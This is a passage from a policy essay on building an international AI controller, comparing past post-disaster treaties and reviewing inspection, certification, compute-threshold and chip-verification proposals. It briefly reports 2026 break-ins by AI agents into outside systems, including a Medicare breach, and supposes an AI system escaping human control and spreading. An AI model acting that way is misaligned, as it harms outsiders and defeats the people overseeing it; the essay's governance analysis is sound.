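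According to The National Archives' *The Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS)*, the convention required lifeboat places for everyone aboard, continuous radio watches on many ships, and regular inspections. It also set up an ice patrol that the United States would run and other countries would help fund. But the delegates created no permanent organisation, and each state remained responsible for its own ships. Britain had listed compulsory Atlantic routes among the options for discussion, but the delegates let shipping companies choose their routes, provided they published them.

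Then the First World War broke out. Only five states ratified the convention by the deadline, and Britain reserved the right to delay enforcing parts of it until the war ended. The UK Parliament's *Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* lists the convention as in force from July 1915, but Khan writes that it never took effect, although its wording should have bound the five states that ratified it. Several countries still wrote many of its rules into their own laws.

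The United States kept the ice patrol going in 1915 and 1916 without a treaty. The patrol finds icebergs and warns ships, but it can't order a captain to change course. Khan reports that since 1913 nobody is known to have lost a life or property to an iceberg in the area it guards. But the patrol depends on the United States, and since January 2017 American law has limited its information to American ships and those of countries that pay their share. Khan thinks this is probably incompatible with the current convention.

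States adopted the treaty for a permanent maritime organisation, now the International Maritime Organization (IMO), on 6 March 1948. It took effect in March 1958, almost 46 years after the Titanic sank. Even then, according to IMO's *Convention on the International Maritime Organization*, its functions were to be "consultative and advisory", and some governments feared it would interfere with free enterprise. The safety convention now covers about 99% of the world's shipping. States still enforce it, and a port can detain a foreign ship that does not comply.

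### The atomic bomb

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. The following January, the UN General Assembly created a commission to propose ways of controlling atomic energy. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented his government's plan on 14 June 1946. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), called for an International Atomic Development Authority that would:

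- own or manage every atomic activity dangerous to world security, including the plants that made bomb material;
- license and inspect all other atomic activities;
- have the sole right to research atomic explosives, so that it would always know enough to recognise a violation.

States that broke the rules would face punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them.

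On paper, this authority met all four conditions for a controller more fully than any body that now deals with AI. Its job of observing would also have been simpler, because nobody else could lawfully run a dangerous plant. Inspectors would only have had to find a plant run by anyone else, without working out what its operators intended.

The Baruch Plan failed because of the order of its steps. The United States would stop making bombs and hand over its knowledge only once the system was working. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb, would have to accept inspection and give up building one while the Americans kept theirs. Soviet Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov called the plan a device for preserving the American monopoly, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. At the end of 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report containing Baruch's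 proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked the plan.

The Baruch Plan might have failed even with better terms. Stalin had started a crash programme to build an atomic bomb in August 1945. Andrei Gromyko, who negotiated for the Soviet Union, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building one.

President Eisenhower proposed a more modest body in 1953, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in July 1957, almost twelve years after Hiroshima. By then the Soviet Union and Britain also had nuclear weapons. The agency promotes peaceful nuclear energy and, under agreements with states, checks that they don't divert material to weapons. It does not own or license plants, and it refers serious violations to the Security Council, where the veto still applies.

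### The Herstatt bank

West German officials closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a medium-sized bank, at the end of the German business day on 26 June 1974. Other banks had already paid it German marks in currency trades but never received the dollars they were owed in New York, where it was still morning. Lending between banks in New York came to a standstill and several other institutions nearly collapsed, according to Citéco's *Collapse of the Herstatt Bank in Germany*. Each country supervised its own banks, but nobody was clearly responsible for transactions between banks in different countries.

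By the end of the year, the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, had set up what became the Basel Committee. Its members soon agreed on a "Concordat", issued in 1975, to divide responsibility for a bank's foreign branches between home and host country supervisors, according to *History of the Basel Committee* by the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the committee. The regulators in the hospital example have no such agreement.

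In 1988 the committee set a minimum for capital, the owners' money that absorbs a bank's losses. Banks had to hold capital worth at least 8% of their loans and other assets, after weighting each for risk. A bank needed £8 million of capital for £100 million of ordinary business loans, but only £4 million for the same amount of home mortgages, which counted at half weight. Virtually every country with internationally active banks adopted the rule.

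The Basel Committee could not force its members to adopt its standards. Under its charter (Basel Committee, 2018), it has no "formal supranational authority" and its decisions have no legal force. Members decide by consensus, promise to write the standards into their own laws by a set date, and submit to reviews of whether they have done so. They had good reasons to cooperate, since countries with strict rules didn't want their banks to lose business to less cautious foreign rivals. In 1987 the United States and Britain also agreed on a capital standard between themselves, which gave other countries, including Japan, a reason to help write the common one.

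The results are mixed. Despite three decades of shared standards, banks entered the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 with too much debt and too little ready cash. The committee did not adopt a full programme for checking members' compliance until 2012. The weakness that Herstatt exposed, in which one side of a currency trade pays hours before the other, persisted until 2002, when private banks launched a service to settle both sides together.

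### Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not tell other countries. Two days later, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout, and Moscow admitted the accident that evening.

Five months after the Chernobyl explosion, states adopted two treaties in Vienna, one on warning other countries about nuclear accidents and the other on helping them respond. The first took effect a month later and now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

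The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) requires a state to "forthwith notify" the countries at risk and the IAEA after an accident that may send significant radiation across a border. The state must say what happened, when and where, then add details such as the cause and the expected spread as they become available. Each party must also keep a contact point open at all hours. In the hospital example, a similar treaty would have given country B a number to call on Saturday and obliged country A to pass on what it knew.

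States granted the IAEA very little else. It passes warnings on, but can't investigate an accident or order anyone to shut down a reactor, and the treaty sets no penalty for failing to report an accident. States don't have to report a near miss that releases nothing across a border, and nuclear weapons are not on the list of activities covered. States can opt out of arbitration and the International Court of Justice, or leave the treaty with a year's notice. The IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* lets each state decide whether to help and on what terms.

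Rules to prevent accidents took much longer. The Convention on Nuclear Safety took effect in October 1996, ten and a half years after the Chernobyl explosion. States that join must have a nuclear regulator and report regularly to one another on the safety of their power plants, but the convention does not provide for inspections or penalties. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, Switzerland proposed a binding amendment on reactor design. In 2015 the parties settled for a non-binding declaration instead.

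### Bhopal and autonomous weapons

On the night of 2 December 1984, toxic gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killing several thousand people within days and injuring hundreds of thousands. The American company Union Carbide owned just over half of the business that ran the plant, so the victims and the parent company were in different countries, as they might be after an AI accident.

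No international body gained the power to inspect chemical plants. India and the United States passed new national laws, and the chemical industry expanded a voluntary safety programme. The International Labour Organization adopted a convention on major industrial accidents in 1993, but most states have never ratified it.

The explosion and acute radiation sickness at Chernobyl killed about 30 people in the first few months, far fewer than died at Bhopal, although later cancers added to the toll. But Chernobyl's radiation reached rich countries, while the gas at Bhopal stayed in one Indian city. Union Carbide also blamed sabotage, which turned the cause of the leak into a legal dispute. No government able to create an international inspectorate stood to gain much from one after Bhopal.

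No single disaster has defined the case of autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets with little or no human control. States began discussing them at the UN in 2013. On 21 November 2026 they agreed in Geneva to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not decide whether it would be binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports. The talks take place under a treaty with 128 parties, any one of which can block a decision.

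A disaster might not have changed the outcome, even if it had hurried the diplomats, because the countries with the most to lose from binding rules could still have blocked the rules.

### How long governments took

| Case | First international response | Later response |
|---|---|---|
| Titanic, April 1912 | Ship safety convention signed after 21 months | Maritime organisation after 46 years |
| Atomic bomb, August 1945 | Baruch Plan proposed after 10 months, never adopted | IAEA after 12 years |
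| Herstatt, June 1974 | Basel Committee after 6 months | Capital standard after 14 years |
| Bhopal, December 1984 | Labour convention adopted after 8½ years | No global controller after 42 years |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Warning and assistance treaties adopted after 5 months | Nuclear safety convention in force after 10½ years |
| Autonomous weapons, discussed from 2013 | Agreement to draft rules after 13 years | Rules due by 2028, force undecided |

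The quickest successes were a place for officials to meet, after Herstatt, and a duty to warn other countries, after Chernobyl. Neither limited what a government could do at home. Agreements on how to run a bank or a reactor took about a decade or more. The 1914 convention is a partial exception, since it set detailed rules for ships in under two years but left enforcement to the states.

The length of the delay also depends on which event it is measured from. Naval officer Matthew Maury proposed separate Atlantic lanes for steamships in 1855, after a collision in fog killed more than 300 people. Five shipping companies adopted lanes voluntarily in 1898, but according to Khan, ship routing was not fully accepted as a subject for international law until 1972.

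### When a disaster leads to an international body

Four conditions recur in the cases that led to lasting international rules or bodies: people could see the harm, they broadly agreed on its cause, at least one powerful state stood to gain from common rules, and an existing organisation could take on the work. The IAEA was almost 29 years old when Chernobyl exploded, and both superpowers belonged to it. The 1914 convention had no such organisation to press for ratification once the war began.

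The conditions are not equally important. Knowing the cause of an accident matters less for a duty to warn than for rules on prevention. An international group of experts blamed Chernobyl mainly on the operators in 1986, then put much more weight on the reactor's design in 1992. The warning treaty did not depend on which account was right. A gain for one powerful state is also not enough if another can block the plan, as Baruch found.

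These conditions come from a handful of cases, most of which are well known because they led to international action. Suppose five out of 100 disasters had led to an international body. A historian who studied only those five bodies would find a disaster behind every one, even though only 5% of disasters had produced one. Khan counts at least 14 commercial and passenger ships lost to ice between 1882 and 1890. None of those losses produced a safety convention, and few people remember them.

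Governments have also acted without waiting for a disaster. Fifty-two of them signed a convention in 1944 creating an international organisation for civil aviation, mainly because they expected air travel to grow after the war. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and to restrict trade in them with countries that stayed out. Scientists had measured a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, but most of the predicted skin cancers had not happened yet. Disasters therefore seem to help bring about international agreements, but they are neither necessary nor sufficient.

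### Do the AI incidents of 2026 qualify?

The break-ins of summer 2026 only partly meet these conditions. They showed that AI agents can harm outsiders, but nobody is known to have died, and Australia learned of the Medicare breach only from OpenAI. Experts also disagree about whether to blame the agents' training or careless security.

The United States and China would both gain from early warning of each other's accidents, which is probably why they agreed on an incident channel in September. The agreement came about two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, at least as quickly as the response to Chernobyl. Like that response, it concerns sharing information. Neither country has shown that it would gain enough from international inspection to accept it at home.

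No existing organisation is an obvious counterpart to the IAEA of 1986. The network of AI institutes does not include China, and the UN panel only advises. To match the pace of the Chernobyl treaties, counting from OpenAI's disclosure, governments would have to adopt a text by 21 December 2026, and none of the autumn's appeals included a draft.

On this evidence, an agreement to warn other countries is achievable. The incidents provide much weaker support for a body that could license or stop frontier models. If such a body follows the usual pattern, it will take years to create, and the models will change many times in the meantime.

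### A disaster that teaches nothing, or the wrong thing

Governments that wait for a disaster assume that people will be able to learn from it. After the Titanic, survivors testified, and American and British inquiries both reported within four months. People might not be able to learn from the first large AI accident in this way. If a system escaped human control and kept spreading, governments would have to negotiate while the damage continued, perhaps without the networks they normally use to communicate. When Baruch warned that "the bomb does not wait upon debate," he was expressing the same fear about nuclear weapons.

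The accident might also be too confusing to lead to an international body. If a power grid failed after an AI agent, a human hacker and a faulty update had all interfered with it, the agent's developer might blame the hacker, the grid company might blame the developer, and two governments might accuse each other of sabotage. Such uncertainty need not prevent a treaty, since states adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 while still disputing where the Covid-19 virus came from. But the agreement came more than five years after the outbreak began, and it explicitly denies the World Health Organization any power to order lockdowns or travel bans.

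Even a clear disaster can lead to a harmful remedy. Partly in response to the Titanic, the United States passed a law in March 1915 that required more lifeboats. The owners of the Eastland, a passenger ship already known to be unstable, had recently added lifeboats and rafts when it capsized at its dock in Chicago that July, killing 844 people. The extra weight high on the ship probably contributed to the capsizing.

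Governments can learn more safely from smaller accidents. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, experts working with the IAEA wrote voluntary guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents and helping other countries respond, which the agency published in 1984 and 1985. When Chernobyl exploded, negotiators could work from these guidelines, which helps explain how they finished two treaties in five months. Governments could draft a similar text for AI now and test its definitions on the break-ins of 2026, even if they can't yet agree to sign it.

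## What an international controller would need

A treaty that only obliged governments to warn one another would need little more than a definition of an incident and a list of telephone numbers. A body that could restrain a frontier developer, or the government that hosts it, would need much more. For such a body, the four conditions mean roughly this:

- Its members agree on a goal. They name the harms they want to prevent and the level of risk at which the body steps in, which the Seoul ministers never managed. They also settle in advance what happens when safety costs one of them its lead.
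- It can act over an objection. It has something to withhold, or a penalty that outweighs the gain from cheating even though some cheats will escape.
- Its process model is current. It knows what the newest models can do, who holds the chips, and how much computing power a given capability takes this year.
- It can observe without relying on the goodwill of those it watches.

An international controller also has to notice a problem, decide what to do and act before the problem causes serious damage. An agent loose in a hospital network does harm within hours, so only the developer or its own government can realistically stop it. An international body might be fast enough to deal with large training runs, which can take months, and weak national rules, which can last for years.

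### How nuclear inspectors keep count

The IAEA has the most developed system of observation. Its checks on civilian nuclear material, called safeguards, begin with the state's own declaration. The government describes each facility and the material in it, and sends preliminary details as soon as it decides to build a new one. Operators keep accounts, and inspectors compare these with what they can count, weigh and measure:

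unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg and ships 90 kg. It should have 510 kg left. If inspectors measure 507 kg, either 3 kg is missing or the measurements are slightly off. To judge whether a gap matters, the agency uses a "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which somebody might be able to make one bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kg. At a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, a measurement error of 1% is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

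The agency also estimates how quickly a state could turn each material into bomb components, assuming it has already built and tested the equipment.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in fresh compounds | The same | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
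| The same materials in used reactor fuel | The same | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The quantities and conversion times come from the IAEA's safeguards glossary. The detection goals come from an older IAEA glossary and determine how often inspectors visit states where the agency has not ruled out undeclared material. A state that diverted weapons-grade metal the day after a monthly inspection could finish the components about three weeks before the inspectors returned. It would still expect discovery within weeks, which may deter it.

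The system is much weaker once inspectors find something. They spent years asking Iran to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites, and on 12 June 2025 the agency's 35-nation board found Iran in breach of its obligations. The agency's statute requires the board to report such a finding to the UN Security Council. The board put this off that day and did not report Iran at its next four meetings either, according to *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (UK government, 2026), a joint statement by four Western governments. It voted to report Iran on 9 September 2026, almost 15 months after the finding. *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (Murphy, 2026) says the Council is unlikely to take concrete action because Russia and China can veto it.

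By then the inspectors could also no longer check the material. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the day after the 2025 finding, the United States soon joined, and Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites. Before the attacks, Iran had enough uranium enriched to up to 60% for ten weapons, if enriched further. The agency doesn't know how much of that uranium survived.

A worse problem with copying this system exactly for AI is that inspections would be weakest in the United States and China. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that in the five states the nuclear treaty recognises as having nuclear weapons, which include both countries, the agency applies safeguards only at selected facilities under voluntary agreements. A similar body for AI could inspect thoroughly in Kenya but would need US agreement to inspect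 in California. Trager and colleagues also point out that the nuclear powers all wanted to keep the bomb from everyone else, whereas the leading AI powers' interests diverge more.

### Audits of states that license airlines

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits governments, which regulate the airlines themselves. Its auditors check whether a country has adequate safety laws, enough qualified inspectors and a working system for licensing pilots and airlines. They publish the results and can flag a "significant safety concern". ICAO can't ground an aircraft, but if a country's oversight falls below the international minimum, other states can bar its airlines from their airspace.

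For example, after an ICAO audit of Thailand found serious weaknesses in early 2015, Japan and South Korea refused new flights by Thai airlines. ICAO publicly flagged the country that June. Within months, Thailand replaced its aviation regulator and began examining its airlines again. ICAO removed the flag in October 2017. The US Federal Aviation Administration, which runs its own assessments of foreign regulators, downgraded Thailand in December 2015 and did not restore its top rating until 2025.

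A country that fails an audit can also get help. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its staff, according to Trager and colleagues.

An aviation regulator can see a foreign airliner land and knows which country licensed it, but a copied AI model may arrive over the internet with nothing to show where it came from. The threat of exclusion also works better on Thailand than it would on the United States, because most countries already depend on American software.

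### Public lists of countries with weak controls

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) operates without a treaty. The G7 countries created it in 1989 to fight money laundering, and its members review one another in two parts. Reviewers first check a country's laws against 40 recommendations. They then judge whether those laws produce 11 practical results, such as convictions and the seizure of criminal money. In a similar review of AI regulation, a regulator backed by a strong statute could pass the first part but fail the second because it had never tested a model.

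A country with serious weaknesses usually goes on the "grey list" and agrees to a plan with deadlines. It leaves the list after reviewers visit and confirm the reforms. The worst cases go on a "black list", and FATF asks its members to take measures against them.

The grey list carries no formal sanctions, but listed countries lose money because banks become wary of them. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that listing reduced the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its annual output. Thousands of private firms enforce the list, so no government has to organise a coalition each time. Chip sellers, insurers and cloud companies could treat countries with weak AI oversight in the same way.

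An international controller would probably be more lenient with powerful countries. In 2016, reviewers for the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the international anti-money-laundering body, gave the United States their lowest rating for finding out who really owns companies. Yet FATF did not put it on the grey list of countries under increased monitoring.

### Certification and the conditional treaty

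Trager and colleagues draw on aviation and banking in proposing an International AI Organization that would certify governments. Certified states would ban imports of products containing AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell those states advanced chips.

Normally a country that wants to punish a cheat has to persuade others to join in. Making these bans a condition of certification would shift that burden to the countries that want to let the cheat off.

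To gain certification, a government might have to license large training runs, the companies that carry them out, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A country without experts could ask the organisation to monitor its companies. The board might reserve some seats for whichever states had the most advanced AI industries at the time, as the IAEA's board does for nuclear technology, and give the rest to other states.

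Trager and colleagues don't explain how a customs officer would recognise AI from an uncertified country inside a car or an accounting program. They acknowledge that one important market could weaken or even destroy the scheme by leaving. If the United States never joined, members would have to ban much of the software they use. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, also excludes systems that states build for military or intelligence purposes.

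The Conditional AI Safety Treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues would ideally cover military models too. AI institutes would examine any model above a threshold of computing power several times during development, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, member governments would have to make sure the developer paused.

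The treaty would therefore let the institutes decide and give governments the means to carry out their decisions. It sets no penalty for a government that does nothing. The institutes would set the threshold, and the treaty doesn't specify what happens if the American institute passes a model that the Chinese institute would stop.

### Singapore's convention and a draft treaty

On 26 September 2026 Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, asked the UN to consider a "Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". He also suggested an institution with some of the functions of the IAEA and the International Telecommunication Union, which sets technical standards for communications. President Erdoğan of Turkey made a similar appeal, Garekar reports. Both countries had backed the Call for Control, which was published by Finland's president and asks states to explore a new institution.

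A framework convention sets out general duties and leaves the details to later agreements, called protocols. Governments can join before they agree on the details, but those may take a long time. States adopted the climate convention in 1992, and its first protocol with binding targets took effect in 2005. They moved faster on ozone, adopting a convention in 1985 and agreeing on the much stronger Montreal Protocol two and a half years later. Some legal scholars therefore recommend listing the protocols, with deadlines, in the original treaty. Singapore hasn't published a text, so its convention could follow either example.

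The most detailed recent draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI, an American organisation, believes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would probably kill everyone if companies built it with anything like today's methods. Scher and colleagues propose halting development until it is safe, which they say could take decades. They published a conference version in July 2026, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the draft's fifteen articles.

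The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which could later admit others. A technical body beneath it would enforce these rules:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 operations, or modify an existing one with more than 10^23. (An operation is one step of arithmetic, and 10^24 is a 1 followed by 24 zeros.)
- Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on the site, and may use only approved techniques.
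- Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips has to be in a declared facility. Each government hands over a register of such clusters within 120 days and updates it at least every 90 days.
- Owners give 14 days' notice before moving these chips.

The draft also restricts research that would make AI more capable. Members could respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions, and ultimately by disrupting a dangerous project themselves.

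On paper, this body meets all four conditions. It also meets the need for speed, because its director could tighten a limit immediately for 30 days. But under the draft's third article, the council must approve surprise inspections by consensus, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. Each country would keep its own intelligence agencies as a check on the other. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses. They also concede that governments don't yet have the will to adopt the plan, so they suggest reaching it in stages.

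### How many chips a threshold represents

Many of these proposals use the amount of computing in a training run to decide which models need attention. An inspector can estimate that amount by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the time they run.

A training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's Senate Bill 53, would need about 29,000 H100 chips running for 100 days. An H100 can theoretically perform 989 trillion operations a second, and in practice might reach about 40% of that, or 4 × 10^14. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one chip would therefore perform about 3.5 × 10^21 operations.

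| Training operations | Where the threshold appears | Chips needed for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | California's SB 53 | 29,000 |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | 2,900 |
| 10^24 | Trager and colleagues' example; upper limit in the MIRI draft | 290 |
| 10^22 | Start of monitoring in the MIRI draft | 3 |

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 29,000 chips this year would take about 4,800 next year and about 800 the year after. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold a year, which would cut the number to about 9,600 next year.

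This also shortens the time inspectors have to detect a run. A developer with 100,000 chips could finish the original run in 29 days, so monthly visits might just catch it. A year later, with a sixfold gain, the same developer would need only five days.

Fixed compute thresholds already miss important models. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. A controller that relied on those estimates would have had the wrong process model.

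Lowering the threshold sixfold every year would work for a while. After five years, though, the threshold would cover anyone who ran four of these chips for 100 days, and a global body can't inspect every university laboratory. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, whose proposed institutions depend on controlling chips, acknowledged in 2024 that its case would weaken if algorithms improved greatly.

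Scher and colleagues would restrict research for this reason. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it, few enough for interviews and whistleblowers to reveal much of what is going on. But a new idea is much easier to hide than a building full of chips. The number of human researchers is also a poorer guide to how much research is happening, since METR found that AI probably caused most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic.

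Chips still matter. Kaplan called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because companies need it for experiments as well as for the final training run. A better threshold might be the total computing power a company controls. Evaluators would then test the company's most capable models, whatever the size of their training runs.

### Checking chips and what they do

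Chips are in some ways easier to count than plutonium, because they have serial numbers and so there is no measurement error. Their supply chain is also more concentrated. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation*, many steps depend on one to three companies, while each item on an international list of sensitive nuclear-related equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

The harder part is finding out what the chips are doing, because a chip can do forbidden work without being moved, whereas plutonium has to leave storage before it can be made into a bomb.

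| Method | What it shows | How a state could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip and where it should be | Smuggle chips, or report working ones as destroyed |
| Data-centre reports | How much computing each customer uses | File false reports, or split a job between providers |
| Inspection | Whether the chips match the register, and with enough access what code they run | Refuse entry, or move chips between sites |
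| On-chip mechanism | A chip's location or type of work, without a visit | Tamper with the chip, or refuse software updates |

Nuclear inspectors already know some of these tricks. The IAEA's glossary describes how a state may borrow material from another facility for the day of an inspection, or replace real fuel with dummy fuel. Inspecting several data centres at once and checking serial numbers would make borrowing harder.

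A registry could start with new chips as they leave the factory. Finding chips already in use is harder, and small gaps matter. If the world had 10 million chips as powerful as an H100 and the registry missed 1% of them, those 100,000 chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in under a month.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in June 2025 that secure on-chip mechanisms were at least two years away, or mid-2027 at the earliest. Until then, governments would have to rely on a registry and physical inspections, possibly with continuous camera monitoring of the chips. These methods require political will more than new technology. Scholefield and colleagues similarly rank on-chip methods as the least feasible, behind inspections, satellite and other remote monitoring, and customs and financial records. The methods that are easiest to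 introduce show where chips go but reveal little about how people use them.

Even perfect chip monitoring would not have prevented the Medicare breach. OpenAI's agent was running in an ordinary test at a known company, and the number of chips would not have alerted an inspector. Chip monitoring can reveal a secret or oversized project, but it can't replace incident reports or model testing.

### Objections and replies

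Many governments don't want foreigners to overrule them, and the White House has rejected global governance of AI outright. Supporters of certification reply that a state could still write its own laws, or stay out and accept the consequences. A small country that needs foreign chips would have little choice in practice, but the United States and China could refuse, so they will probably join only if they gain something. Inspection could make their claims more credible to each other. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared his inspectors to those who check lifts, since people would have less faith in a certificate signed by the building's owner. A government that says it has slowed its AI development would likewise have trouble convincing a rival on its word alone.

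Inspectors might steal the secrets they see. In 1999, American officials acknowledged that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq for its own purposes. The MIRI draft would let officials examine training data only under supervision and would forbid inspectors to take data or storage devices away, but an inspector could still remember a clever method. Trager and colleagues would reduce the danger further by letting national regulators deal with their own companies while the international body checked the regulators. Foreign governments would then have to trust conclusions drawn from evidence they had not seen.

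A powerful government or the AI industry might capture the body. *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* (Alvira, 2026) describes Iran's accusation that the IAEA's director is biased. Fair or not, the accusation gives Iran a reason to refuse cooperation. Trager and colleagues suggest limited terms for staff and quotas for each region. In the MIRI draft, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve a training run, so neither country has to trust a neutral official, but either could hold up the other's companies for commercial reasons. Other countries would initially have no vote on the council and would have to hope that the two governments did not agree on something that suited only themselves.

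A body that can close data centres and keep track of researchers could also become dangerous. Scher and colleagues accept this, but argue that uncontrolled development is worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. This argument is persuasive only if superintelligence is likely. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* instead proposes giving one international project a monopoly on AGI, meaning AI that can do almost any mental work a person can. The model is Intelsat, through which governments jointly ran communications satellites. One aim is to stop the leading country from sliding into dictatorship, but whoever gained control of the project would have no competitor. Keeping the power to inspect separate from the power to stop a developer would limit the damage a corrupt official could do.

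Critics who expect an international body to be slow can point to Iran. The usual remedy is to let officials act first and ask the members afterwards, as the director could under the MIRI draft. This helps with tasks the members have already delegated. It would have done little in Iran's case, because the inspectors had reported and the governments then waited. A treaty could reduce that delay by having penalties start automatically unless members voted to stop them.

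Finally, a mistake by an international controller can spread to every country under it. When the US Federal Aviation Administration approved the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, regulators elsewhere largely relied on its judgement. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, the EU followed a day later, and the American agency a day after that. Although other regulators had relied on the American approval, they could still ground the aircraft without waiting for the agency. An international body for AI could preserve this protection by setting only minimum standards and leaving each country free to block a model that the body had approved.
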